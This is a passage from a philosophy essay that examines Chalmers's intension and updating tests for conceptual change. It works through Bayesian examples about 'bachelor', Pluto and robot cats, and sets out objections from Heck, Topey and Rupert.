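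Short descriptions of cases cause another problem because people fill in the missing details with their own beliefs. Suppose Karl would call the one-horned animal a "Pferd" this year, but next year he reads that horned animals can never breed with horses and answers no. He may have kept his concept and only learned some zoology, if he always thought that a "Pferd" must be able to breed with other horses. If the description had included the animal's ability to breed with horses, his reading would not have changed his answer. Chalmers therefore requires descriptions full enough to settle the answer for anyone who reasons ideally. Given such a description, a subject who changes her answer has either reasoned badly or changed her concept.

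Finally, the descriptions need a restricted vocabulary. If a description includes the sentence "This man is a bachelor", we learn nothing about Fred's concept from his answer. The vocabulary must be rich enough to determine which other words apply, without containing them. Chalmers uses a vocabulary called PQTI in *Constructing the World* (2012), which Richard Kimberly Heck summarises in *Chalmers on Analyticity and A Priority*. It covers physical truths, truths about what conscious experience is like, and indexical truths, which locate the subject with words such as "I" and "now". A final clause adds that nothing relevant has been left out. Chalmers argues that an ideal reasoner who knew all this about a world could work out every other truth about it without further evidence.

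Many philosophers doubt that claim. Even if it is true, nobody could read a complete physical description of a world, let alone reason ideally about it. The repaired test therefore works as a definition of conceptual change that we can apply only roughly, by using shorter descriptions and trusting that the details we leave out don't matter.

### The intension test

The repairs leave Chalmers with a difficulty about circularity. It is natural to say that a sentence S is true in a case with full description D when a subject could know "If D, then S" a priori, which means without relying on experience for her justification. But Quine's arguments threaten the a priori along with the analytic, so this definition would assume something he rejects. Chalmers avoids it by using conditional credence. He writes cr*(S|D) for the credence in S given D that the subject would have if she reasoned ideally.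 Her intension for S is true in the case if cr*(S|D) is high, and false if it is low. This gives his first criterion, the intension test:

A subject's intension for S changes between t₁ and t₂ if and only if cr*(S|D) goes from high to low, or from low to high, for some full description D of a case.

We used a rough version of this test, with a very short D, when we asked the two Pluto models to suppose that Pluto existed and was just as the old textbooks described.

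Credences between high and low complicate the criterion. Suppose an astronomer in 2000 is undecided about whether a small body in a belt of icy debris is a planet, so her cr*(S|D) for such a case is 0.5. By 2005 it has risen to 0.95. As Chalmers words the criterion, her intension has not changed, because her credence never went from low to high. This seems right if she has only made a vague concept more precise. But suppose another astronomer's credence falls from 0.95 in 2000 to 0.5 in 2005 and 0.05 in 2010. Her credence goes from high to low over the whole decade, but not in either five-year step. She would therefore have the same concept in 2000 as in 2005, and the same in 2005 as in 2010, but different concepts in 2000 and 2010.

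Identity is transitive, so sameness of concept should carry across any number of steps. We could ensure this by treating "neither true nor false" as a third value of the intension and counting any change of value as a change of concept. But then every decision about a borderline case would count as conceptual change. The criterion would also need an exact boundary between high and middling credence, which would be somewhat arbitrary.

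### When the basic vocabulary changes

The intension test compares a subject's responses to the same description at two times, but the words in the description may also have changed their meaning. Suppose a woman learns that a certain door is deep red, and judges that it is crimson. A year later she uses "red" for green things, while "crimson" means what it always did. Given the same description, she now takes "deep red" to mean deep green, so she denies that the door is crimson. Her conditional credence in "The door is crimson" has gone from high to low, so by the test "crimson" has changed its intension, when only "red" has.

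We could fix this by requiring that the words in the description keep their meaning, but then we would need a way to tell whether they have. We can't use the intension test on "red" if "red" is part of the basic vocabulary. If the description says that the door is red and we ask whether the door is red, the woman will answer yes in both years, whatever she means by the word. Chalmers acknowledges that his method gives only trivial results for the basic words and is therefore incomplete.

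Chalmers connects this problem with the indeterminacy of translation. Quine considered Carnap's test a serious challenge, and Chalmers reads the argument in *Word and Object* partly as a reply to it. The test seems to escape that argument only because the linguist takes the meaning of her descriptions for granted. In the door example, changing one basic word produced a false alarm, but the test would not detect a permutation of reference.

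The criterion fails as a complete account of what makes two concepts the same, because it presupposes sameness of meaning for part of the language. It can still show whether one word has changed relative to others that we have independent reason to think stable. In the dispute over Pluto, for instance, astronomers on both sides seem to have agreed on what "mass", "radius" and "orbit" meant, so we could use those words to describe cases and find out whether "planet" had changed. Chalmers thinks that even this limited use gives a helpful analysis of Quine's examples, but he offers a second criterion, partly because he wanted to rely less on notions that Quine disputed.

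### The updating test

The second criterion uses a person's ordinary credences and the evidence she actually acquires, so it doesn't require complete descriptions of possible worlds or the enormous idealization they involve. It relies on conditionalization, the rule that if she learns exactly E, her new credence in S should equal her old credence in S given E.

In *Probability and Propositions*, Chalmers gives an example of this rule that involves a change of belief about someone's identity. "Wanda Tinasky" was the pen name of an unknown author who wrote comic letters to newspapers in northern California in the 1980s. Many people suspected the novelist Thomas Pynchon, but in 1998 the English professor Don Foster found that the letters closely resembled the work of an obscure poet, Tom Hawkins. Suppose that Foster had narrowed the candidates down to these two and thought them equally likely.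 If the resemblance had probability 0.99 supposing that Hawkins was the author and 0.01 supposing that he was not, Foster's credence in "Tinasky is Hawkins" given the resemblance was

(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99.

When he found the resemblance, his credence should have risen from 0.5 to 0.99. This is a large change in his beliefs about Tinasky, but it gives no reason to think he changed what he meant by the name.

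In this example Chalmers attaches credences to assertions as well as to the propositions they express, and the updating test depends on his doing so. Suppose that Fred's word "bachelor" comes to express a new concept. His credence in each proposition may have followed conditionalization perfectly, while the sentence "All bachelors are untidy" has moved from one proposition to another. His credence in the sentence can then jump without any corresponding evidence. Chalmers states the rule for sentences as follows:

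If a fully rational subject learns exactly E between t₁ and t₂, and the content of S stays the same, then the subject's credence in S at t₂ equals their credence in S given E at t₁ (cr₂(S) = cr₁(S|E)).

Here cr₁ and cr₂ are her credences at the two times. The rule follows from conditionalization for propositions if a subject's credence in a sentence is always her credence in the proposition it expresses. It also follows that if E was all she learned and cr₂(S) differs from cr₁(S|E), then either she was not fully rational or the content of S has changed.

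The content of a sentence can change without anyone learning a new concept. The content of "It is raining" normally depends on when somebody says it, and Chalmers sets such cases aside. But he counts some shifts of context as "conceptual change". For example, a speaker may accept in one conversation, but not in another, that people are bald only if they have no hair at all. "Bald" keeps its standing meaning in English, but it may express different concepts in the two conversations.

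### Fred in numbers

Let B be "All bachelors are untidy", and let E state all the relevant evidence Fred acquires between t₁ and t₂, namely that an unmarried man of 25 appears to keep a tidy flat. In both versions of the story, Fred is confident of B before and after he meets the man. The numbers here are invented, since Chalmers needs only "high" and "low" credences.

| | Prefigured | Postfigured |
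|---|---|---|
| Credence in B at t₁ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Credence in E at t₁ | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Credence in "B and E" at t₁ | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Credence in B given E at t₁ | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Credence in B at t₂ | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the prefigured version, Fred thinks at t₁ that bachelors must be over 30. A tidy man of 25 is then irrelevant to B, and Fred's credence in B given E is 0.19 / 0.20, or 0.95. When he meets the man, his credence in B stays at 0.95, as conditionalization requires.

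In the postfigured version, Fred starts with the ordinary concept of a bachelor. He doubts that he will ever see evidence like E, but if he did, he would almost certainly have to give up B. He would keep a small credence in B because someone else may have tidied the flat. His credence in B given E is 0.002 / 0.04, or 0.05, so his credence in B should fall to 0.05 after he meets the man, but it stays at 0.95. If Fred was fully rational throughout, the content of the sentence has changed.

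The result doesn't depend on his being certain of E. A more general rule, due to the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, covers uncertain evidence:

cr₂(B) = cr₁(B|E) × cr₂(E) + cr₁(B|not-E) × cr₂(not-E).

Suppose Fred only glances into the flat and becomes 90 per cent confident of E. In the postfigured version, his earlier credence in B given not-E was 0.948 / 0.96, or about 0.99. His new credence in B should be 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.14, which is still far below 0.95.

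The mismatch is in a whole sentence, so it does not show which word has changed. We can find out by applying the test to simpler sentences. Suppose Fred's credence in "This man is a bachelor" given E was high at t₁, but he rejects that sentence at t₂. If his credence in "This man is tidy" at t₂ matches his conditional credence at t₁, then "bachelor" is the word that has changed.

Chalmers continues the story with a case in which the other word, "tidy", may seem to change meaning. Fred meets a man of 35 with a spotless flat, and insists that the man isn't tidy because his sock drawer is a mess. To judge whether Fred's concept of tidiness has changed, we have to include the sock drawer in the evidence. Fred may have thought at t₁ that anyone with a spotless flat was tidy, and also that nobody with a messy sock drawer was. If we left the drawer out, he would seem to have changed his concept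 when he had only learned something more about the man.

The example also shows how Chalmers answers Quine's claim that we can hold any statement true come what may. Fred can do this with B, but if he starts with the ordinary concept and remains rational, he must change a concept to do so. Quine's claim could hold without irrationality or conceptual change only if a subject's conditional credence were never low, whatever the sentence and whatever the evidence. This is plainly false, since most people who believe that it is sunny have a low credence in "It is sunny" given that they look outside and see heavy rain. Chalmers's answer assumes that Quine was talking about what we can rationally hold true, and Topey disputes that assumption.

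### Robot cats

Quine's other claim was that no statement is immune to revision. Chalmers tests it on "All cats are animals", an example from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Let C be this sentence, and let E state evidence that the furry creatures in our houses are robots controlled from Mars, while all the other creatures we see are organic. Putnam argued that if we discovered this, we would reject C and conclude that cats are not animals.

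A person can have a credence in C on the supposition that E is true, even though nobody has a precise credence in something as unlikely as E. In *Probability and Propositions*, Chalmers explains conditional credence with a conditional bet. A ticket pays £1 if all cats are animals and nothing if they are not, with a refund if E is false. Someone who considers 10p a fair price for the ticket has a credence of 0.1 in C given E. She can set this price without deciding how likely robot cats are.

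If that is her price now and she later rejects C because she has learned E, her judgment is prefigured and she has only updated a belief. Chalmers concludes in *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*, a handout on the same argument, that C was then not analytic for her to begin with, at least if analytic sentences must be ones we could become certain of by ideal reflection. But suppose she considers 95p a fair price, because she thinks any robots in our houses would only be imitation cats. If she then learns E and says that cats are robots, her judgment is postfigured. Her credence in C should have stayed near 0.95, so either she has reasoned badly or "cat" now expresses a different concept for her.

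Readers can try the test on themselves, and their answers may differ. One person could have meant *animal of a certain kind* by "cat" and another *whatever kind of thing these creatures are*, even though nothing in their lives had revealed the difference. Both would say "Cats are robots" if they followed Putnam's advice, but only the first would have changed her concept.

Within this framework, Quine would have to show that for every sentence S, there is possible evidence E given which a rational subject has a low credence in S. Chalmers admits that this is less obviously false than the corresponding claim about holding sentences true, but he sees no good argument for it. Quine pointed to adjustments we can make elsewhere in our beliefs, but these often violate conditionalization. Testimony provides a better argument, since we might rationally give up almost any claim if somebody who seemed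 to reason much better than we do told us it was false. Chalmers replies that a claim we would give up in this way can still be a priori, and that the argument may not apply to ideal reasoners.

Chalmers also proposes a kind of sentence that seems very hard to revise. It has the form "If D, then S", where D completely describes a possible world, including all the evidence available in it, and S is clearly true given D. The sentence is understood as false only when D is true and S is false. Evidence that agrees with D is already part of D, so it can't make S less likely given D. Evidence that conflicts with D shows that D is false, which makes the whole sentence true. Such sentences are much too long for anyone to use, but they define intensions. So even if all the familiar examples of analytic sentences were revisable, he could keep his notion of an intension.

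### What a match shows

Chalmers thinks the connection between rational inference and sameness of concept is constitutive, meaning that it is part of what it is to keep a concept. His example in the handout is someone who accepts "It is raining" and "If it is raining, the match is off", then a moment later rejects "The match is off" without having learned anything new. Either she is irrational or at least one of her words has changed its meaning. The updating test applies the same reasoning to inferences that are only probable.

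This makes a mismatch significant, but a match does not prove that the concept has stayed the same. Suppose that between t₁ and t₂ Fred starts to use "bachelor" for sociable men, and learns only that it rained on Tuesday. At t₁ he was confident that unmarried men are untidy, and at t₂ he is equally confident that sociable men are. His credence in "All bachelors are untidy" is 0.95 at both times, as conditionalization requires, even though the sentence's content has changed.

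The intension test would detect this change. In a world where every unmarried man is untidy and one sociable married man is tidy, the sentence was true under Fred's old concept and is false under his new one. The intension test is the stronger criterion in this respect because it covers every possible case and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a change of intension. The updating test covers only the evidence that the subject acquired.

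We can strengthen the updating test by adding suppositions. If Fred is rational, learns exactly E, and keeps the content of his sentences, then for any further sentence F to which he gives some credence at t₂,

cr₂(S|F) = cr₁(S|E and F).

This follows from applying conditionalization to "S and F" and to F, and dividing the first result by the second. Let S be "All bachelors are untidy", let E be the news about Tuesday's rain, and let F be "At least one sociable married man is tidy". At t₁ Fred's credence in S given E and F was about 0.95, because a married man's tidiness had no bearing on S. At t₂ his credence in S given F is close to zero, so his conditional credences show a mismatch that his unconditional credences did not.

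Each additional supposition brings the updating test closer to the intension test and its problems. The equation is reliable only if F has also kept its content, so we again need an independent reason to think that the words in F have not changed in meaning. A mismatch is also still a sign of conceptual change only in someone who is fully rational. Chalmers can stipulate that Fred is fully rational without weakening his reply to Quine, because the fact that irrational people may hold on to or reject any sentence does not help Quine. To know whether a real subject has kept a concept, we need separate evidence of how well that subject reasons.

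## Does the conditional-credence criterion draw the line in the right place?

Critics have argued both that Chalmers's criterion can count a concept as changed when it has stayed the same and that it can miss a real change. Some of their objections apply only to the updating test, which compares a subject's credence after she learns something with her earlier credence conditional on it. Others also apply to the intension test, which compares her verdicts about fully described cases at two times.

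### Learning how other people use a word

Heck describes a change that both tests miss. Suppose Nora accepts "All bachelors are unmarried", and then finds to her surprise that most people reject it. They call a man a bachelor unless he and a partner have agreed to be exclusive, whether or not the two are married. To them, a husband in an open marriage is a bachelor, and dictionaries define the word this way too. It would be rational for Nora to adopt the common usage and reject the sentence. If she does, she seems to have changed what she means by "bachelor".

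The updating test shows no change, because Nora's earlier dispositions already covered this discovery. If someone had asked her to suppose that people used the word this way, she would have rejected the sentence on that supposition. Her credence in the sentence is now low, matching her earlier credence in it conditional on the evidence.

The intension test gives the same result. A full description of a world settles how people there talk, and an ideal reasoner who supposed that her own world was like that would reject "All bachelors are unmarried". A defender of the test might answer, following Kripke, that we describe other possible worlds in our own language. We could then say that all bachelors in that world are unmarried, even though its inhabitants would speak falsely if they uttered that sentence. Heck replies that Chalmers can't use this point, because he asks subjects to consider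 each case as actual. If someone who supposes that the lakes contain XYZ should say that water is XYZ, then someone who supposes that her neighbours use "bachelor" in the other way should reject "All bachelors are unmarried".

### Does Nora defer to other speakers?

Chalmers could answer that Nora has kept her concept. He thinks people use some words deferentially, letting their community decide what the words apply to. When someone uses "bachelor" this way, the concept they express is partly about language, and is close to *what people here call "bachelor"*. If Nora uses the word deferentially, she had this concept all along and has only learned what it applies to. Chalmers contrasts such cases with his own use of "and", for which he wouldn't defer to anyone.

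This reply works for a person who has picked up a word without learning its definition. It is less convincing for Nora, who knew a definition and had applied it for years without help. It also makes concepts very easy to keep. An astronomer who adopted the 2006 definition of "planet" because her colleagues did would keep the same concept, however different the two definitions were. Heck adds that if most words work like this, very few sentences are analytic, and Chalmers's argument against Quine succeeds but establishes little.

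We might limit the tests to people who fully understand the word. If full understanding means knowing enough to apply the word without asking anyone, Nora had it before her discovery, and the problem remains. If it means keeping to one's own usage whatever other people say, the tests would work, but only for speakers like Humpty Dumpty, who said his words meant what he chose them to mean. Heck doubts that talking this way is rational.

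### Can we ignore evidence about words?

An obvious repair is to exclude metalinguistic evidence, which is evidence about how people use words. Suppose Nora knows a man called Tom who is in an open marriage. Her credence in "Tom is a bachelor" was 0.02 before her discovery and is 0.95 after it. Her earlier credence conditional on the facts about usage was also 0.95, so the updating test finds a match. If we exclude those facts, and she has learned nothing else that bears on Tom, her credence should have stayed at 0.02. The test then detects the change, because her new credence is 0.95.

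Heck argues that we can't justify this repair without already knowing which facts fix meaning. "Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. If we suppose that two different bodies appear in the evening and the morning, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is false. If we suppose instead that other people use the two names the other way round, we should reject "Hesperus is sometimes visible in the evening". Chalmers needs to allow the first supposition and exclude the second. He can't exclude the second simply because it changes facts about language, since the first also changes one, namely that the two names refer to the same thing. He would have to say that only the second changes the facts that fix meaning. But if we knew which facts those were, we could check directly whether they had changed, and we wouldn't need a test based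 on credences.

This is a strong argument against using the repaired test to define conceptual change. It is a weaker argument against using the test as a rough working method, since we can often recognise evidence about usage, such as a dictionary entry, without a theory of what fixes meaning. Remarks that could be about either words or things are harder to classify. Suppose an astronomer returns from a year without news and hears a colleague say, "There are only eight planets now." If something has destroyed a planet, the remark is evidence about the solar system. If astronomers have redefined "planet", it is mainly evidence about the word. To decide whether to ignore the remark, she has to find out whether her colleague still means the same thing by "planet" as she does, which is the kind of question we wanted the test to answer.

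Chalmers raises a related objection in Chapter 7 of *Constructing the World*. The updating test uses a sentence E to describe what the subject learns, and the meaning of E may also change. His reply, which Topey quotes and accepts, is that learning E usually doesn't involve using the sentence E. Suppose a woman considers in May how she would respond if she saw a red door, and in June she sees one. What she calls its colour in June doesn't matter, as long as her words in May correctly described what she later saw. The reply is less helpful if she learns about the door from a letter. She has to interpret the writer's word "red", and a change in her own use of the word may affect what she concludes. A subject that gets all its evidence as text, as many language models do, is always in this position.

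### When a change of meaning is rational

Nora changed her usage because of what other people said. Topey argues that evidence of any kind can give us a reason to change what a word means, and that a rational person takes such reasons into account before she has the evidence. If he is right, a rational change of meaning never produces a mismatch.

He starts by assuming that sentences have meanings, so that he can show what would follow. Let p₁ to pₙ be the propositions that a sentence S might express, and let Eₜ be all the evidence a person has at time t. He defines exp(S, p, E) as 1 if S ought to express p on evidence E, and as 0 otherwise. A fully rational person's credence in S is then

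cr(S) = Σᵢ exp(S, pᵢ, Eₜ) × cr(pᵢ).

For simplicity, Topey assumes that S ought to express exactly one proposition at a time. Every term in the sum except one is then zero, so under the formula her credence in S should equal her credence in the proposition that S ought to express.

For conditional credence we also have to choose which evidence determines the meaning of S. She could use only the evidence she actually has:

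cr(S|E) = Σᵢ exp(S, pᵢ, Eₜ) × cr(pᵢ|E).

Or she could also use the evidence she is supposing:

cr(S|E) = Σᵢ exp(S, pᵢ, Eₜ and E) × cr(pᵢ|E).

How the updating test classifies Fred depends on this choice. Fred continued to accept "All bachelors are untidy" by denying that a tidy unmarried man of 25 was a bachelor. Let p₁ be the proposition that all unmarried men are untidy, and p₂ the proposition that all unmarried men over 30 are untidy. Given the evidence of the tidy man, Fred's credence is 0.05 in p₁ and 0.95 in p₂. Suppose, implausibly, that meeting this man makes it reasonable to restrict "bachelor" to men over 30.

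| | Meaning depends on actual evidence only | Meaning depends on supposed evidence too |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition that the sentence expresses when Fred supposes the evidence | p₁ | p₂ |
| Credence in the sentence given the evidence, before he meets the man | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Credence in the sentence after he meets the man | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Result of the updating test | Mismatch | Match |

If meeting the man does not make the restriction reasonable, Fred has changed the meaning for a bad reason. Then he isn't fully rational, so his mismatch isn't the kind Chalmers needs.

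The result for Fred holds for any rational subject who follows the rule that includes the supposed evidence. By conditionalization, her new credence in each proposition equals her old credence in it given E. Her later evidence is her earlier evidence plus E, so S ought to express the same proposition that it ought to have expressed when she was only supposing E. Therefore cr₂(S) = cr₁(S|E), whether or not the meaning of S has changed.

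Topey supports this rule with a case much like Nora's. If several thousand English speakers told him that not all vixens were foxes, he would have to change his use of "vixen" and reject "All vixens are foxes". He thinks it would be strange if he had to reject the sentence on learning this but accept it on merely supposing it. Quine's followers have another reason to agree, because the other rule requires a person to separate her reasons for choosing a language from her reasons for believing facts, and Quine denied that anyone can do this.

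Chalmers agrees that some choices about what words should mean are better than others, but he considers the reasons practical. On his view, Fred can choose badly and still respond correctly to the evidence about bachelors, so his mismatch would show a change of meaning after all. A follower of Quine won't accept this answer, because Quine thought practical considerations such as simplicity also help determine what we should believe.

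People who already accept that words have meanings can avoid the problem by asking the subject to suppose the evidence while using her words as she uses them now. Most speakers could do this for "vixen", and their answers would then follow the rule that uses only actual evidence. But because the instruction mentions present meaning, the test no longer gives Quine an independent reason to believe in meanings. Topey's argument defeats Chalmers's attempt to provide such a reason. It doesn't show that the test fails for people who already accept meanings, and Topey himself is inclined to think that the notion of meaning is sound.

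Topey discusses only the updating test, but a similar problem seems to arise for the intension test. Suppose that in 1990 an astronomer considered a full description of a solar system with hundreds of icy bodies like Pluto, and decided it would be best to call none of them planets. If she later discovered such bodies and adopted the new definition, she would count as having kept her concept on both tests. Ignoring metalinguistic evidence would not help, because she based her decision on the bodies and not on what anyone called them.

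### A change that leaves the credences alone

The updating test missed the change when Fred began to use "bachelor" for sociable men. Topey gives an example in which the change is harder to detect. "Equilateral" has its usual meaning at first, and later comes to mean the same as "equiangular". Before the change, a rational person has credence 1 in the sentence "In Euclidean geometry, all equilateral triangles are equiangular", because it is a theorem. Afterwards her credence is still 1, whatever evidence she has acquired in between, because the sentence now means only that equiangular triangles are equiangular.

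No extra supposition can expose her change as one did Fred's, because she is certain of the sentence on any supposition. We can find the change by trying other sentences. A rhombus has four equal sides but usually has unequal angles, so "All equilateral quadrilaterals are equiangular" was false before the change. After it, the sentence is true by definition, so her credence in it goes from 0 to 1 although she has learned no geometry. The test therefore needs many sentences that use the word in different ways.

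Neither test can handle a slightly different case. Suppose a school introduces the word "trigon" for a triangle with three equal sides, and later redefines it as a triangle with three equal angles. An ideal reasoner can prove that the two definitions apply to exactly the same triangles. No sentence about trigons changes its truth-value in any possible case, so the word's intension stays the same. Yet a pupil who thinks of trigons in terms of their sides seems to have a different concept from one who thinks of their angles. If so, different concepts can have the same intension, and even a perfect test for change of intension will miss some changes of concept.

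### Experience and skill

Other critics argue that the updating test raises false alarms. Rupert (2016), in *Embodied Knowledge, Conceptual Change, and the A Priori*, claims that experience can change how we apply a concept in ways we could not have predicted from a description of the experience. He cites the psychologist Daniel Schwartz's work on a puzzle about two glasses of equal height, one wide and one narrow, filled to the same level. The puzzle asks whether water starts to pour from both glasses at the same angle of tilt. People seem to solve it using unconscious expectations about forces and movement, which they acquired by handling things, rather than a mental picture built from a spatial description, which gets in their way.

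Rupert thinks scientific work depends heavily on skills like this, for example when researchers design an experiment or judge whether some hidden factor has distorted their data. After years of practice, a scientist may reject a claim that she would earlier have accepted however those years had been described to her, which violates conditionalization. Rupert doesn't call her irrational, because he takes successful science as his model of rationality. He also denies that she has changed her concept. He thinks cognitive science does best to identify a mental representation by its form and by what it represents, both of which can stay the same while a person's habits of applying it change.

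A trainee radiologist might look at a scan and have a credence of 0.2 in "This bone is fractured", then look at the same scan after a year of training and have a credence of 0.9. Reading a written account of the training in advance would not have raised her credence that far, so the updating test finds a mismatch. But she has become better at recognising fractures, and it would be odd to say that she has a new concept of a fracture.

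Topey replies to Rupert that Chalmers needs only a coherent notion of ideal rationality, which humans need not meet. An ideal trainee could have used the training scans and their diagnoses to work out what the disputed scan showed. The reply protects the criterion as a claim about ideal subjects, but it implies that we can learn nothing about the real radiologist's concept from her mismatch.

The intension test does better here. A full description of the bone settles whether it is fractured, and given that description, the radiologist would reach the same verdict before and after her training. It is less clear that a full physical description would settle questions about causation, knowledge or moral responsibility, the concepts that interest Rupert. He admits that research has not yet shown how far bodily skill shapes these concepts.

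He also objects that if conditional credences determine concepts, hardly any two people share a concept, since hardly any two people would respond the same way to all possible evidence. It would then be hard to explain how they can disagree about anything. This is a good reason not to use the updating test to define what it is for two people to have the same concept. The intension test is less vulnerable to this objection because it ignores differences in how people respond to incomplete evidence.

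### Changing the starting credences

A person's priors are the credences she has before she gets new evidence, and they determine her conditional credences. According to Topey, the philosopher Gary Ebbs argued in 2014 that people may rationally reset their priors when they find it useful. Suppose a juror has a credence of 0.9 in "The defendant is guilty" given that an eyewitness identifies him. That night, without any new evidence, she decides that she has been trusting eyewitnesses too much. The next day an eyewitness identifies him, and her credence rises only to 0.6. She has violated conditionalization, but she still means the same thing by "guilty".

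Chalmers replies that we can set such cases aside, as long as we can distinguish them from conceptual change. The updating test alone can't do this, because either resetting priors or changing concepts could move the juror's credence from the expected 0.9 to 0.6. Topey thinks that Quine's followers, at least, should not allow people to reset their priors, because Quine wanted new theories to stay close to old ones where possible, and replacing one's priors arbitrarily revises a whole system of beliefs. If there were good reasons to respond differently to the evidence, rational priors would already have allowed for them. An ideal juror may have such priors, but real jurors often notice late that they have trusted a kind of evidence too much.

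We can sometimes tell the two processes apart by looking at other sentences. The juror's new distrust of witnesses will also lower her credence in "He was in the shop" and "He wore a red coat" when a witness reports them. If her concept of guilt had changed instead, we would expect mismatches in sentences about guilt, including those that don't depend on witnesses, but none in the sentence about the coat.

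*Quinean Updates* (2018), a paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, also defends Quine against the argument from conditionalization, but without asking for exceptions to the rule. It argues that his two claims, properly understood, are largely consistent with Bayesianism, the theory that rational people update by conditionalization. It is easy to see how a strange belief can survive such updating. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent confident that it is sunny, and also thinks that she hallucinates rain on three sunny days in ten and sees rain on nine wet days in ten. She looks out and seems to see rain. Her new credence that it is sunny should be

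(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.75.

She has obeyed the rule and still believes it is sunny. Chalmers would say her priors are unreasonable, and he may be right, but conditionalization doesn't show this. He needs further principles about which priors are rational.

Topey raises a similar problem for Chalmers's very long sentences of the form "If D, then S", which were supposed to be rational to accept whatever the evidence. The proof assumes that a rational person is certain of whatever follows logically from what she supposes. Most of Quine's followers reject this assumption because they think evidence could give us reason to change our logic.

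These replies limit what Chalmers can prove against Quine, but they give no reason to think the updating test misclassifies anyone whose priors are sensible and whose logic stays the same.

### Irrationality or a new concept?

One objection Chalmers lists is that nobody can draw a principled line between conceptual change and irrationality. Heck gives an example that shows the difficulty. In 1828 Noah Webster's dictionary defined marriage as the legal union of a man and a woman for life. Suppose we could tell Webster everything that has happened since, and he still denied that two men can marry. Perhaps this would follow from what he meant by "marriage", in which case the word has since changed its meaning. Or perhaps he would just be stubborn, and an ideally rational Webster would agree that they can. To know what an ideally rational Webster would say, we would first have to settle moral,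 political and perhaps religious questions, which we can't do with the rules of probability. Heck thinks the word has always stood for the same institution, and that the institution and people's opinions about it have changed.

This difficulty affects both tests, since they depend on what a subject would judge if she reasoned well. In easier cases we can make some progress by asking questions on which the subject has nothing to defend. If Fred is only stubborn about his generalisation, he will probably still call tidy men of 25 bachelors when he makes a guest list for a party. If "bachelor" now expresses a different concept for him, he will leave them off that list too.

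Rattan (2014), in *Epistemological Semantics beyond Irrationality and Conceptual Change*, argues that the choice between these two diagnoses is too narrow. He agrees with Chalmers that Quine's arguments do less lasting damage than many people think, but rejects his explanation. He traces the mistake to rational dispositionalism, roughly the view that a subject's dispositions to judge, when she reasons ideally, determine her concepts. He proposes a broader account of concepts and good reasoning, and connects it with Gottlob Frege's notion of sense, the way a thinker grasps what she is thinking about.

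Heck's example may be a case that needs such an account. Someone might come to understand better what marriage is, and change judgments she previously had no reason to doubt, while still thinking about the same institution. But if we allow this possibility, we need some way to tell when it has occurred. Otherwise, we have three possible explanations for a mismatch and no better way to choose among them.

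### Subjects without conditional credences

All these comparisons assume that the subject had a conditional credence before she got the evidence, and Chalmers notes that she may not have had one. Rupert recalls that when he first heard philosophers' puzzles about personal identity, he seemed to face a choice about how to apply the concept. Suppose we ask someone whether she would survive if a machine destroyed her body and built an exact copy elsewhere. If she has never thought about it, she may have no credence to report. If we press her for a number, she may decide on the spot, and a later mismatch would show only that she has changed her decision.

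The philosopher Laura Schroeter, whose work Rupert discusses, argues that our concepts don't contain complete instructions for new cases. Suppose the clear liquid in our lakes had turned out to be a mixture of many chemicals. People who lived with it might reasonably have decided that water was a culinary kind, defined by its use in cooking and drinking. They might have been able to decide this only after the discovery. Chalmers answers that they would have acquired a different concept of water. Topey adds that someone who only supposes that they have some evidence can in principle reason about it as well as someone who has it.

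Even if this is true, perfect reasoning before the discovery would not produce a single answer if two rational people with the same concept could respond to the evidence in different ways. The updating test would then have no earlier credence to use, and the intension would have no value for that case. This may be the right result if earlier usage left the matter open. But it limits the tests where we most want to use them, because people often start to ask whether a concept has changed when they meet evidence that nobody had considered.

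### What a mismatch can establish

In an ideal subject, a mismatch is sufficient for conceptual change if she keeps her priors, we have included all her evidence, and she uses her words in their present sense when she supposes that evidence. But a concept can also change without a mismatch, as the case of "equilateral" shows. The case of "trigon" suggests that even the intension test can miss a change of concept.

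With real people, a mismatch is only an indication of conceptual change, and its strength depends on how often mismatches occur without such change. They can occur because people reason badly, reset their priors or acquire new skills. Suppose, using invented figures, that one word in ten has changed its concept, and that a single sentence shows a mismatch for 90 per cent of the words that have changed and 30 per cent of those that have not. The probability that a word with a mismatch has changed is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25 per cent.

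A more specific pattern would be better evidence. We could look for a word whose sentences show mismatches in several unrelated contexts, while sentences that depend on the same evidence but don't contain the word show none. Fewer changed words might pass this stricter test, say 60 per cent, but perhaps only 2 per cent of unchanged words would. The probability that a word with this pattern has changed would then be 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.018), or about 77 per cent. Before using such figures for a real subject, we would have to measure how often the pattern appears when we have independent reason to think no concept has changed.

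## What other criteria for sameness of concept are there?

Chalmers identifies a concept by how confident a subject would be in various sentences under various suppositions. Other theorists start from the inferences a concept is used in, its causal history, its function, or the statistical structure of what it describes. Each approach gives a criterion we can apply to the two Pluto models.

### Inferential role

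On an inferential-role theory, two words express the same concept for a thinker if and only if the thinker would draw the same inferences to and from sentences containing them. The theory suits words such as "unless" and "quickly", which license inferences but don't stand for objects. It also explains how "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" can express different concepts although both name Venus. An ancient astronomer would have inferred "It appears in the evening" from "It is Hesperus", but not from "It is Phosphorus". Chalmers's criterion is similar, since conditional credence measures how strongly a thinker takes one sentence to support another.

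The main difficulty is that almost any new belief changes some inferences. *Meaning Holism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of how the change could spread. "Squirrel" is inferentially linked to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". If all of a word's inferences fix its meaning, a change in the meaning of "squirrel" also affects the meaning of "animal", and so on through the whole language. Philosophers call this meaning holism, which is different from Quine's holism about evidence.

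The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore considered this a strong reason to reject the theory. Suppose a woman stops believing that dogs are good pets. She now draws different inferences with "dog" and "pet", so according to the theory both words express new concepts. Then there is no single thought that she used to accept and now rejects, so she hasn't changed her mind. By the same reasoning, the A model lost its old concepts of a planet and a koala when it gave up a belief about Pluto.

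Holists can reply that even if all of a word's inferences help to fix its meaning, different sets of inferences might fix the same meaning, just as an election can have the same winner after a few people change their votes. But then we need to know which changes in inference change the meaning.

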